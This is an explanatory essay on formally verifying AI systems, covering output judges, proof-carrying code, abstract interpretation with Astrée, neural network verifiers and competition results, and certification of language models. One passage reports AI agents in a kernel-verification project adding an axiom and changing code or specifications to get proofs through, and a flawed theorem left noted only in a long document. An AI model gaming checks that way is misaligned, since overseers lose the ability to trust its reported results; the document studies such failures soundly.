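Bounded outputs are the simplest example. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that outputs its confidence that a picture shows a cat. If a final step replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1, every output lies between 0 and 1. This guarantee holds for all inputs, but it is modest, since the network can still output 0.97 for a picture of a dog. A similar step could limit each payment to $500, but enforcing the daily cap would also require tracking the running total.

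Developers can also ensure that an output never falls when a particular input rises. For example, a lender may want to be sure that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score. This is guaranteed if no weight is negative and each unit's output never falls when its weighted sum rises. A higher input then can't lower any value in a later layer, so it can't lower the score. Developers can keep the weights from becoming negative by training other numbers and using their squares as the weights.

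This restriction also excludes some good networks. A ReLU network without negative weights can compute only functions whose slope never decreases as an input rises, so it cannot represent a score that rises with income up to $100,000 and then stays level, even though that score never falls. More complex designs avoid this problem.

The easiest property to build into an agent is that it stops. Melo and colleagues suggest a fixed limit on the number of steps, and also a utility function that subtracts a penalty for running time, so that continuing eventually becomes worse than stopping. The step limit works for any weights, but the utility function works only if the agent maximizes it, and their paper is about whether a trained system pursues its specified objective. Stopping can also do harm. If an agent cancels an insurance policy at step 99 and would have bought the replacement at step 101,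 a limit of 100 steps leaves its owner uninsured.

If an agent must halt within the same number of steps on every input, its other properties are decidable. Melo and colleagues argue that guaranteed halting is enough, but it isn't. For example, a program could receive a number n, run another program M on a fixed input w for n steps, and make a forbidden payment if M has halted by then. This program stops on every input, but no algorithm can determine for every M and w whether it ever makes the payment. Melo and colleagues also treat checking 2⁸⁰ cases as tractable, but a memory with 2⁸⁰ possible states holds only ten characters of text.

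### How much an output judge assumes

More broadly, Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts proved to have a desired property. They start with a finite set of models that have the property and operations that preserve it. Every system built from these also has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. The method works well for halting, because a finite chain of parts that halt also halts. It fails for properties that can be lost when parts are combined. For example, two parts that each pay a recipient at most $500 a day can together pay $1,000.

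One method guarantees acceptable outputs by adding a judge, a program J(i, o) that returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. If J rejects the model's output, the system returns a fallback that J accepts. The proof that the system returns only acceptable outputs is very short, because J accepts whatever the system returns. The proof applies to any model that halts, however badly trained. The method also avoids checking 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs in advance, because J examines only the output that the model has just produced.

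Melo and colleagues assume they already have J, but they acknowledge that defining it would be the main obstacle in practice. J is easy to write for the payment cap but not for the privacy rule. A learned judge for that rule would guarantee only that the judge approved each email, not that the email followed the rule. Melo and colleagues distinguish their own judge from Constitutional Classifiers on the same grounds, because those are learned filters that block harmful outputs without a provable guarantee.

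J also needs facts that may not be in the request or the email, such as whose operation went well. It has to take earlier outputs into account too, because an agent could send half of a card number in one email and the other half in the next. Melo and colleagues note that a judge defined for single outputs no longer guarantees anything once the model runs in an agent's loop.

Finally, every input needs an acceptable fallback that the system can find. Melo and colleagues' definition of a judge requires that such a fallback exist. Doing nothing is the obvious choice, and it always satisfies the payment cap. But if J also requires the rent to arrive on time, there may be no acceptable output when the bank account is empty on the day rent is due.

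### Checking what a model produces

Proof-carrying code suggests another way to use an unverified model, by having it produce something a machine can check. The payment assistant's owner could require the assistant to submit each program with a proof that the program stays within the cap. A program without a valid proof would never run, and the owner would not need to know anything about the assistant's weights.

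Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to inspect the agents' proofs, because Rocq checked them, but they did have to get the main theorem's statement right. That statement depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions and about 21,000 lines that describe the processor, which is still a lot to trust but far less than 1.3 million lines. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes a similar division of work on a smaller scale. Claude Opus 4.6 turned two written proofs into Isabelle proofs of about 2,000 lines each, for about $140 apiece, while people concentrated on whether the definitions and theorems matched the originals.

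When one of the agents working on xv6 had to verify a function that contained a bug, it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get around the problem. Others altered specifications to make their proofs easier. Rocq can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so an added axiom is easy to find. If an agent makes one function's specification too weak, the proof of the main theorem usually fails.

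A flaw in the main statement is more dangerous, because the proof can still be valid. At one point, the theorem about recovery from power failures assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it proved nothing about recovery. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned of it only when they asked whether all the projects were finished.

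The method suits tasks where someone can state exactly what counts as a good result, and where checking the result takes much less work than producing it. Many products only partly meet these conditions.

| Product | What a machine can check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | The conclusion follows from the axioms | Whether the theorem is the one people meant |
| Program with a proof | The program meets its specification | Anything the specification leaves out, such as leaks through timing |
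| School timetable | No teacher or room is double-booked | Whether the timetable suits the pupils |
| Email | The recipient is on the approved list | Whether the text discloses private information |
| Medical advice | Every dose is within a stated limit | Whether the treatment is right for the patient |

The difficulty of checking a result can depend on how much the result is supposed to achieve. Confirming that a delivery route visits every address and is under 100 miles long takes only addition, but showing that no shorter route exists may require a huge proof.

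The result also has to be complete before it has any effect. A program can be held back until its proof is checked, but each message in a negotiation influences the other side as soon as it arrives. By the time there is an agreement to check, the assistant may have revealed the highest price its owner would pay. A valid result also doesn't show what an agent did while producing it, since an agent could delete every other file on the computer and still deliver a valid proof.

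## Abstraction: proving facts about all inputs with approximate values

A type checker can establish facts about every run of a program because it ignores exact values and tracks only their types. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, does the same with more informative descriptions, such as "a number between 0 and 500". The analysis runs the program on these descriptions instead of particular values. Each description is an over-approximation, meaning it includes every value that can occur and perhaps some that cannot.

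### Running a loop on intervals

Suppose the payment assistant writes a program that pays off a debt in installments. The total paid starts at $0. While it is below $480, the program pays another $30 and adds $30 to the total. All amounts are in whole dollars.

The analysis must find which totals are possible each time the program tests whether to continue. It starts with the interval [0, 0], which contains only 0. One payment adds 30, so the total can be 0 or 30, and the smallest interval that contains both is [0, 30]. Another payment extends it to [0, 60]. For this program, the process would end after about 17 rounds, but a debt of a billion dollars would require millions, and the process would never end for a program that kept making payments forever.

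A step called widening prevents this. When a bound keeps rising, the analysis replaces it with infinity, which gives [0, ∞). It then checks whether one more payment could take the total outside this interval. The program pays only if the total is at most 479, so the total afterward is between 30 and 509. Including the starting value gives [0, 509]. This lies inside [0, ∞), so the analysis can stop. It can also tighten the interval to [0, 509], which still contains the starting value and every total that a payment can lead to from inside it. When the loop ends, the total is at least 480, so it is in [480, 509].

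This result is sound by induction. The interval contains the first total, and if it contains the total before a payment, it contains the total afterward, so it contains every total however many payments the program makes. Widening keeps the result sound because it only adds values to the interval. An invariant is a fact that holds every time a program reaches a certain point, such as "the total is between 0 and 509".

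The analysis has proved that the program pays at most $509, which would satisfy a cap of $550. With the owner's cap of $500, the analysis raises an alarm because it cannot rule out a total of $509. This alarm is false, because the program always stops at $480.

The false alarm disappears if the analysis also records the remainder when the total is divided by 30. The remainder is 0 at the start, and adding 30 does not change it. The only multiple of 30 between 480 and 509 is 480, so the program stays under the cap. This refinement would not help with a program whose installments vary, and by Rice's theorem no refinement can remove the false alarms for every program. For any finite collection of programs, however, some abstraction is precise enough to remove them all, as Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2007) point out in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, though someone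 still has to find that abstraction.

### Astrée and the Airbus software

Blanchet and colleagues built Astrée, an analyzer that tries to prove that a C program never divides by zero, reads outside an array, produces a number too large for its type, or commits another run-time error. The language already defines what counts as such an error, so nobody has to write a specification. The team concentrated on control programs, which repeat one main loop of reading the sensors, computing, sending commands, and waiting for the next clock tick.

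The researchers developed Astrée using a program of 132,000 lines that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume every alarm false. An earlier version of the analyzer raised 1,200 alarms. The researchers traced alarms back to their causes and added abstractions that could express the missing facts. One tracks the sums and differences of pairs of variables. Another relates true-or-false variables to numbers, so that if B records whether X is zero and the program divides by X only when B is false, the analyzer can prove the division safe. A third describes digital filters, which smooth sensor readings by mixing new readings with earlier results. These refinements reduced the count to 11 alarms, and to three for some versions of the program. Astrée's invariant for the main loop contained about 82,000 separate facts.

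In November 2003, Astrée analyzed the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, in 80 minutes on a PC and proved it free of run-time errors with no false alarms. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, nobody had done this for such software before. Analyzers typically raise false alarms for 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations, and a person would have to investigate each one.

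Two Airbus engineers, Souyris and Delmas, later showed in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that people outside the research team could do this work. Astrée took six hours to analyze a control program of about 200,000 lines. The first run raised 467 alarms, and adjusting the general settings reduced them to 327. Many of these came from one function that estimates values between the entries of a table and divides by the difference between two neighboring entries. The engineers could see that neighboring entries always differed by more than 1, but Astrée had merged all positions in the table into one description, so it could not exclude a difference of zero. They added a hint to analyze each position separately, which reduced the count to 11 because it also removed alarms in code that used the function's results. A hint like this cannot make the analysis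 unsound, since it affects only how Astrée divides the work.

At least one of the last 11 alarms was genuine. It flagged a constant that was too large for the variable that stored it, a case where the C standard leaves the result to the compiler. The engineers eventually eliminated all the false alarms. They also stress that a program without run-time errors can still be unsafe, since it could do all its arithmetic correctly and turn an aircraft the wrong way.

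Astrée's precision depends on limiting it to a narrow class of programs that use no recursion and request no new memory while running. Another version handles programs with several interacting tasks. After four years, it could analyze 1.6 million lines of Airbus software but raised many alarms, according to ANR's *INS*, a summary of projects funded by France's national research agency.

Unlike most verifiers for neural networks, Astrée also allows for rounding in every operation.

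### Bounding a small network

A feedforward ReLU network is in some ways easier to analyze than flight software. It has no loops, so the analysis needs no widening, and it consists only of weighted sums and ReLU operations. But it can have a huge number of these operations, and each one can make the description less precise.

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units, and the output

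y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

This is the absolute value of x, so its true maximum is 1. Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1.5. Intervals place each unit's output in [0, 1], so the sum of the two outputs lies in [0, 2] and the proof fails. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once, but intervals can't rule this out because they describe each unit separately.

Linear bounds keep the connection to x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. Likewise, ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The sum of the two bounds is

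(x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1,

so y is at most 1, and the proof succeeds. Splitting the input at 0 works too, even with intervals. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, the roles are reversed, so y is at most 1 in both cases.

### Linear bound propagation

Methods in the CROWN family apply linear bounds to whole networks. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) notes that CROWN is mathematically identical to DeepPoly, another well-known method.

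Let z be a hidden unit's weighted sum, and suppose the verifier has established that z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit always outputs z, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. In both cases, the unit is exactly linear. Otherwise, the unit is undecided, and the verifier encloses it between two lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where the slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, as in the example.

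To find an upper bound on the network's output, the verifier starts at the last layer, where the output is a weighted sum of hidden units. It replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its upper line and each unit that has a negative weight with its lower line. This gives a weighted sum of units in the previous layer, and the verifier repeats the replacement until only the network's inputs remain. It then computes the upper bound by setting each input with a positive weight to the top of its range and each input with a negative weight to the bottom. The verifier needs l and u for every hidden unit, and it finds them by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers first.

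The choice of λ affects how tight the bounds are but not whether they are valid. In the example, a slope of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second gives a lower bound on y of x, which can be as low as −1. If the slopes are equal, the terms cancel and the bound is 0, the true minimum. Modern verifiers automatically adjust the slopes of all the undecided units to get the best bound they can, and they can stop at any time because every intermediate choice gives a valid bound.

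Even the best lines sometimes fall short. The larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 can be written as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the upper line for the hidden unit is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₂ gives (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses this example to show that describing units one at a time loses information.

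### Exact solvers and branch and bound

Verifiers can recover the lost precision by considering the two states of an undecided unit separately. In the last example, one such split proves the exact bound of 1. If x₁ − x₂ is at most 0, the unit outputs 0 and the network returns x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, the network returns x₂ + (x₁ − x₂) = x₁, which is also at most 1.

| Method | Upper bound on ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), x from −1 to 1 | Upper bound on max(x₁, x₂), inputs from 0 to 1 |
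|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 2 |
| Linear bounds | 1 | 1.5 |
| Linear bounds after splitting one unit | 1 | 1 |
| True maximum | 1 | 1 |

The first exact verifiers gave the whole problem to general-purpose solvers. One way to do this represents the state of each undecided unit by a variable b that must be 0 or 1. The unit's output r must then satisfy four conditions:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ ub and r ≤ z − l(1 − b).

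If b = 1, the second and fourth conditions force r to equal z. If b = 0, the first and third force r to be 0. The solver searches for values of all the variables that violate the specification, and if none exist, the network meets it. If b could be a fraction, r could rise exactly to the slanted upper line that CROWN uses, so the difficulty comes entirely from requiring b to be a whole number. Baader and colleagues report that these solvers could handle only small networks.

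Branch and bound splits a problem into cases only when fast linear bounds can't settle it. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if they prove the specification. Otherwise, it picks an undecided unit and creates two smaller problems, one in which the unit is on and one in which it outputs 0. It computes new bounds for each, discards those it can settle, and splits the rest again. The cases together cover every input, so the specification holds if it holds in each case. A single input that violates the specification refutes it. Once every unit is decided, the network is linear on the remaining inputs, and an exact check is easy.

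The number of cases can double with each undecided unit, from about a thousand for 10 units to a billion for 30, as expected for an NP-complete problem. But fixing one unit as on or off often determines the state of others. In the absolute-value network, x ≥ 0 turns the first unit on and the second off, so only two of the four combinations need checking.

The order of the splits matters a lot. In a toy network from *Learning to Split* (2025), splitting one unit lets the verifier discard half of the problem immediately, but splitting another establishes only which of two inputs is larger. Verifiers therefore score the undecided units and split the most promising one. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes how the verifier Marabou estimates each unit's effect on the total amount by which a tentative solution violates the network's constraints.

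Verifiers can also split input ranges, but *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that this is usually worse for networks with many inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, while halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in a small image gives 2⁷⁸⁴. Splitting an input may also miss the source of the error. For max(x₁, x₂), splitting the range of x₁ at ½ still leaves a bound of 1.33 on the upper half.

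*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) mentions capping the number of cases as one way to limit computation, though this makes the verifier incomplete. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines optimized slopes with branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues report that it also uses exact solvers for some smaller networks.

### What relaxations cannot do

A relaxation replaces a network's exact behavior with a larger set that is easier to compute with, such as an interval or the region between two lines. Researchers have proved that some of the resulting imprecision is unavoidable no matter how the network is designed.

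Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line, where the middle point belongs to a different class from its neighbors. They show that for every ReLU network that classifies these points, interval analysis fails to prove some true statement about the network's robustness. Their theorem covers statements about inputs arbitrarily close to the border between two classes. If the specification leaves a fixed gap there, interval analysis can prove it for some network. An earlier theorem, which Baader and colleagues cite, guarantees that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it with interval bounds as accurate as desired. That theorem does not guarantee that the network is small or that training will find it.

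For networks with a single hidden layer, a gap between the classes does not guarantee that interval analysis can prove the classification correct. Mirman and colleagues place points two units apart, label them alternately 1 and −1, and require the network to output exactly these values at the points. The network must also keep the right sign within a distance of ½ from each point. With nine or more points, interval analysis cannot prove this sign requirement for any single-hidden-layer network that outputs the exact labels, even though some of these networks satisfy it.

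Linear bounds do better, but they have limits too. Baader and colleagues prove that for every ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂), a relaxation that treats units one at a time gives inexact bounds on some range of inputs. Yet someone who knows that the maximum never falls when an input rises can find the exact highest output without a relaxation, by running the network once with both inputs at their highest values.

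Some relaxations describe several units together, and they can give exact bounds for a network that computes max(x₁, x₂). But Mao and colleagues prove that these methods are also incomplete, even if they describe all the units in a layer as precisely as a convex set allows. A convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. In their example, a layer with two units can output (2, 0) and (0, 2), but never (1, 1), the point halfway between them. Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains (1, 1). The next layers add up each value's distance from 1. The true minimum of this sum is 1, but it would be 0 at (1, 1), so no convex description of the layer is enough to prove that the output is above 0.

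Multiplying the output by a large number can make the error arbitrarily large. Describing several layers together does not solve the problem in general either. If the method describes any fixed fraction of the layers together, short of 100%, Mao and colleagues can construct a deeper network on which it fails by inserting layers that do nothing between the two important parts. They checked all their proofs by computer.

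These theorems rule out a complete verifier that uses only a convex relaxation, however much computation it uses, though they don't show how often relaxations fail on trained networks. Complete verifiers therefore also split the problem into cases, and better relaxations can reduce the number of splits. Mao and colleagues show that the most precise relaxation of a single layer never needs more cases than one that treats units separately, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer, though each case takes more computation.

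### Training networks that are easier to verify

Airbus's software was suitable for Astrée partly because it followed strict rules, such as using no recursion. The closest equivalent for neural networks is certified training, which rewards a network for being easy to verify but does not restrict what it may contain.

Certified training reduces the network's error across a small region around each training example, whereas ordinary training reduces it only on the example itself. It uses a relaxation to compute an upper bound on the error anywhere in the region, then adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. If the bound becomes low enough, it proves that the network gives the right answer throughout the region. After training, developers can apply the same relaxation, or a more precise verifier, to new inputs.

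Without such training, verification with relaxations often fails. Mirman and colleagues note that for ordinarily trained networks, fast methods could verify only a small percentage of the images on which no attack succeeded. This happens mainly because errors accumulate from layer to layer. Suppose every unit has 100 inputs, with weights of 0.5 or −0.5, and each of the network's inputs can vary by 0.01 in either direction. A unit's weighted sum in the first layer can then vary by 100 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. In interval analysis, each later layer can multiply the range by 50 again, giving up to 25 after two layers and 1,250 after three. The real variation may be tiny because positive and negative changes largely cancel, but interval analysis ignores this cancellation. Certified training encourages smaller weights and less reliance on cancellation.

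Surprisingly, training with intervals has usually produced better networks than training with tighter relaxations. Baader and colleagues cite an explanation from earlier research. Training makes small changes to the weights in the direction that lowers the error bound. With tighter relaxations, the bound can jump suddenly or depend on the weights in complicated ways, which makes a good direction hard to find. Interval bounds change more smoothly, but they push the network so strongly toward simplicity that it makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Mao and colleagues suggest that training with relaxations that describe several units together might reduce this loss of accuracy, but they leave practical algorithms to future work.

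A programmer following a coding standard can replace a recursive function with a loop and keep its results exactly the same. Certified training, however, changes what the network computes and reduces its accuracy, so developers may have to choose between a more accurate network and one about which they can prove more. The training also optimizes only the property its designers specified, usually local robustness around the training examples, so it does not help with the assistant's privacy rule.

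### What an author supplies

Astrée and branch and bound both remove false alarms by splitting a problem into cases that are easier to describe. The Airbus program had more than 10,000 global variables, but the alarm pointed to a specific line in one function. The engineers could read that function and see that one variable was a position in a table and that splitting on it would help. A network verifier, by contrast, has to choose among hidden units whose purpose nobody recorded, so it relies on numerical scores.

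Besides the variable names, the program's division into modules helped the engineers. A module has a defined task, and the rest of the program uses it without depending on how it works inside. The table function was a module, and once the engineers had dealt with it, alarms disappeared in many places. Networks have layers, and some reuse the same weights across an image, but training need not give each part a separate task. A function that a person would put in one place may be spread over thousands of units that also do other things.

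Programmers also rely on facts about their code when they write it, such as that table entries always increase. An engineer can state such an invariant, and a tool can check it. Astrée's researchers could likewise design an abstraction for digital filters because control engineers already understood how filters behave. Training produces weights without such facts.

The installment program's false alarm disappeared because the program had a variable for the total, which was always a multiple of 30. A network trained to produce the same payments might have no unit that represents the total. Its outputs might also be only approximately right, say $29.98 or $30.03, and then the fact that removed the alarm would be false.

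## What has been proved about neural networks, and for which properties

The yearly competition for neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP, gives the best overview of what people can prove about trained networks. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 3,373 problems in the main track, and the winner solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists only seven tools for 2025.

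### What the competition measures

Ladner and colleagues call each problem an instance, which consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. For example, a tool may have 100 seconds to determine whether a classifier is locally robust around one test image. The tool solves the instance by proving that the specification holds or by finding an input that violates it.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, so the network fails its specification in more than a third of the solved instances. In 45 instances involving three networks that recognize traffic signs, it found 36 counterexamples and no proofs.

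The share of instances with a proof does not measure safety either, because researchers choose the instances to compare tools. They propose sets of instances, called benchmarks, and a benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. Some proposers remove easy cases. The vision transformer benchmark leaves out images for which a standard attack found a counterexample and images that a basic form of CROWN could easily verify. Another benchmark consists of networks built from logical formulas, half of which are satisfiable. Almost a third of all instances come from a single benchmark about sentences, and dropping it would raise the share of instances with a proof from 59% to 68% without making any network safer.

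### Why a small network can be harder than a large one

The table shows the winner's results on seven benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
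| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the two vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications and only 123 of the transformers' 200. One reason is that some of the VGG-16 specifications allow only a single pixel to change. Most hidden units then stay either on or off across all the allowed inputs, so the network is almost linear over them. VGG-16 also consists of weighted sums, ReLU units and maxima, which linear bounds describe fairly well. The bounds are less precise for a transformer because its attention layers multiply numbers that both depend on the input and use exponentials to turn scores into weights. Removing easy images also made the transformers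 look harder to verify.

The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so splitting the input ranges works well for them.

Larger networks take more memory to verify. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard tools must hold a network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds on one graphics processor. The weights alone take about 4 GB for a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units. Splitting both the weights and the coefficients across two processors halved peak memory but made the bounds much looser in deeper networks. Splitting only the weights reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% and left the bounds unchanged. In branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes of the hidden units take up most of the memory, so splitting the weights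 helps less.

### Certified accuracy

Researchers usually summarize such proofs for image classifiers as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the answer stays correct for every image within a stated distance. Distances are usually written as fractions of 255 because each color value of a pixel ranges from 0 to 255. At distance 2/255, every value may rise or fall by up to two levels, a change people can't see.

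Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks for the competition using a recent form of certified training. α,β-CROWN ran 10,000 checks on each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check.

| Images and distance | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
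| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

The CIFAR-10 images show ten kinds of objects, such as dogs and trucks. Networks trained without regard to verification classify well over 95% of them correctly. A developer who wants proofs at distance 8/255 has to accept much lower accuracy, and still gets a proof for only about one image in three.

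Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. These used about 35 days of computing and left it uncertain how robust the networks are. At distance 2/255, the normal network is robust on at least 66.04% of the images, and on 72.62% if every check that timed out concerned a robust image. For the wide network the range is 60.28% to 74.61%, so it might be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy. Ladner and colleagues warn that verification is becoming a bottleneck for this kind of training, since better networks are of little use if proving that they are better takes too much computing.

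Certified accuracy is also of little use for predicting how a network will classify new photographs. Two pictures of the same dog, taken a second apart, can differ by far more than eight levels in thousands of pixels, which puts each picture outside the certified region around the other.

### When verifiers are wrong

Nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance. If two tools disagree, the organizers run the network on the counterexample from the tool that reports a violation. This exposes a false proof only if some tool finds a valid counterexample.

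The competition recorded 955 wrong answers from a tool called Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, and one from the winner. These totals include invalid counterexamples, false alarms that are much less dangerous than false proofs. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. Vibecheck, which took second place with 3,108 solved instances, had no recorded errors, although its developers had Claude Code write it within two months.

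A tool with no recorded errors may still have made some. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling, and may report that a specification holds when it finds none. Its developer says these answers are not sound, but 204 of them counted as correct. On the vision transformers, the tenth-placed tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances, far more than the winner did. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or a bug. It gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. A false proof on this one would probably go unnoticed, because the benchmark's proposers had removed the images with known counterexamples.

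Some benchmarks therefore contain known answers. In one, researchers hid counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 of the 60 instances, Vibecheck in 39 and PyRAT in seven. A deliberately simple tool that relied on a standard attack found none. The winner's only wrong answer came on this benchmark.

Rounding makes it harder to decide which answers are wrong. For example, if a network returns its input unchanged and inputs range from 0 to 1, a verifier can prove that the output is at most 1. Earlier competitions allowed small deviations from the constraints, so another tool could have submitted the input 1.00005 as a counterexample, and both answers could have counted as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the input constraints exactly, and the organizers compute the output with one fixed program. If the output violates the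 specification only when they allow for an error of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not refute another tool's proof.

This makes the scoring repeatable, but it doesn't close the gap Szász and colleagues found between a proof about real numbers and the network people run. The fixed program also rounds, and another chip may round differently. Developers can allow for rounding by proving a stricter specification, such as an output of at most 0.99 when the limit is 1, if they also have a proof that rounding changes the output by less than 0.01. PyRAT takes rounding into account when it runs on an ordinary processor. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate program could check them, as in proof-carrying code.

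### Regions, neighborhoods and boxes

A proof can cover every input of practical interest when a few numbers describe the whole situation. The specifications for the aircraft networks, for example, cover large regions of the five inputs, but the ten properties cover only part of the possible situations. α,β-CROWN settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. In the original research, some had taken days and others never finished.

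The control certificates cover all of them, within fixed bounds. Here a second network examines the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, and marks some states as safe. The verifier must prove two things:

- No marked state breaks the safety rule.
- From every marked state, the controller takes the machine to another marked state.

By induction, a machine that starts in a marked state never breaks the rule. The marked states serve the same purpose as the interval [0, 509] did for the installment program. α,β-CROWN proved both conditions for six of the 12 networks and refuted the other six. A proof would be useless if the network marked no states, so developers also have to check how many it marks.

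Proofs of local robustness cover much less. One benchmark tests whether an indoor robot still recognizes an object when its camera moves slightly, in some cases by only a hundredth of a millimeter. The winner solved 99 of the 100 instances, 93 of them with proofs. These proofs cover only a few images and tiny camera movements around them, so they no longer apply once the robot crosses the room.

With language, it is hard even to decide which region a specification should cover. The sentence benchmark has two small classifiers, one that detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot and one that detects medical questions. The benchmark adds misspelled and reworded versions of a sentence, and a language model called Sentence-BERT turns each version into a list of 30 numbers. The test is whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest 30-dimensional box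 that contains these lists.

Most points in the box probably don't correspond to any sentence, so many of the 662 counterexamples may be inputs that nobody could type. A new rewording may fall outside the box, where the 418 proofs don't apply. The proofs also don't cover Sentence-BERT, which does most of the language processing.

### Language models

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that exact solvers and abstract interpretation still work only for small networks, though it predicts that researchers will eventually be able to prove individual properties of models with billions of parameters. Versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, are among the largest models on which researchers have tried similar methods.

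In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, keeps the same first choice for the next token when each number representing the prompt's tokens can change by up to 0.002. Their method certified this for 45 of 50 prompts when it considered only the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 of 50 when it considered the whole vocabulary. For GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, they examined only the attention in one layer. In 41.1% of cases, they certified that the same token keeps getting the most attention. Each sample took about 45 minutes. ZonoGPT, another method from the same month, also targets large GPT models, so these may not be the largest models certified.

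These results are not strictly proofs, because beyond the first layer the figures depend on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. A fully proved bound exists, but it is much looser. The regions are also very small. A change of 0.002 is about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the region around a prompt contains no other text. The certificate therefore covers only one message that a user could send, the original, and running the model once on that message would show its first choice.

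*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds for much larger models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on the probability that the response to a given prompt has a property that a program can check. It builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most likely unfinished one. Suppose the finished responses with the property have a total probability of 0.55, those without it have 0.05, and the rest of the tree is unexplored. The probability that a response has the property then lies between 0.55 and 0.95, and further exploration can only narrow this range.

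Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on insecure code, toxic language and leaks of private data. With the same budget, it identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier that drew random samples. Showing that a prompt is safe is harder, because a response counts as a violation as soon as a leaked address appears but counts as compliant only when it is finished, and any single long response is very unlikely. If the model gives each token of its most likely 100-token response a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. A verifier would have to examine a vast number of such responses before their probabilities added up to nearly 1.

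BEAVER runs the model many times and adds up the results, without looking for structure in the weights, so its result holds only for the prompt tested. Wadhwa and colleagues sample prompts to cover more of them, which gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof for every input.

### Proofs from an explanation of the network

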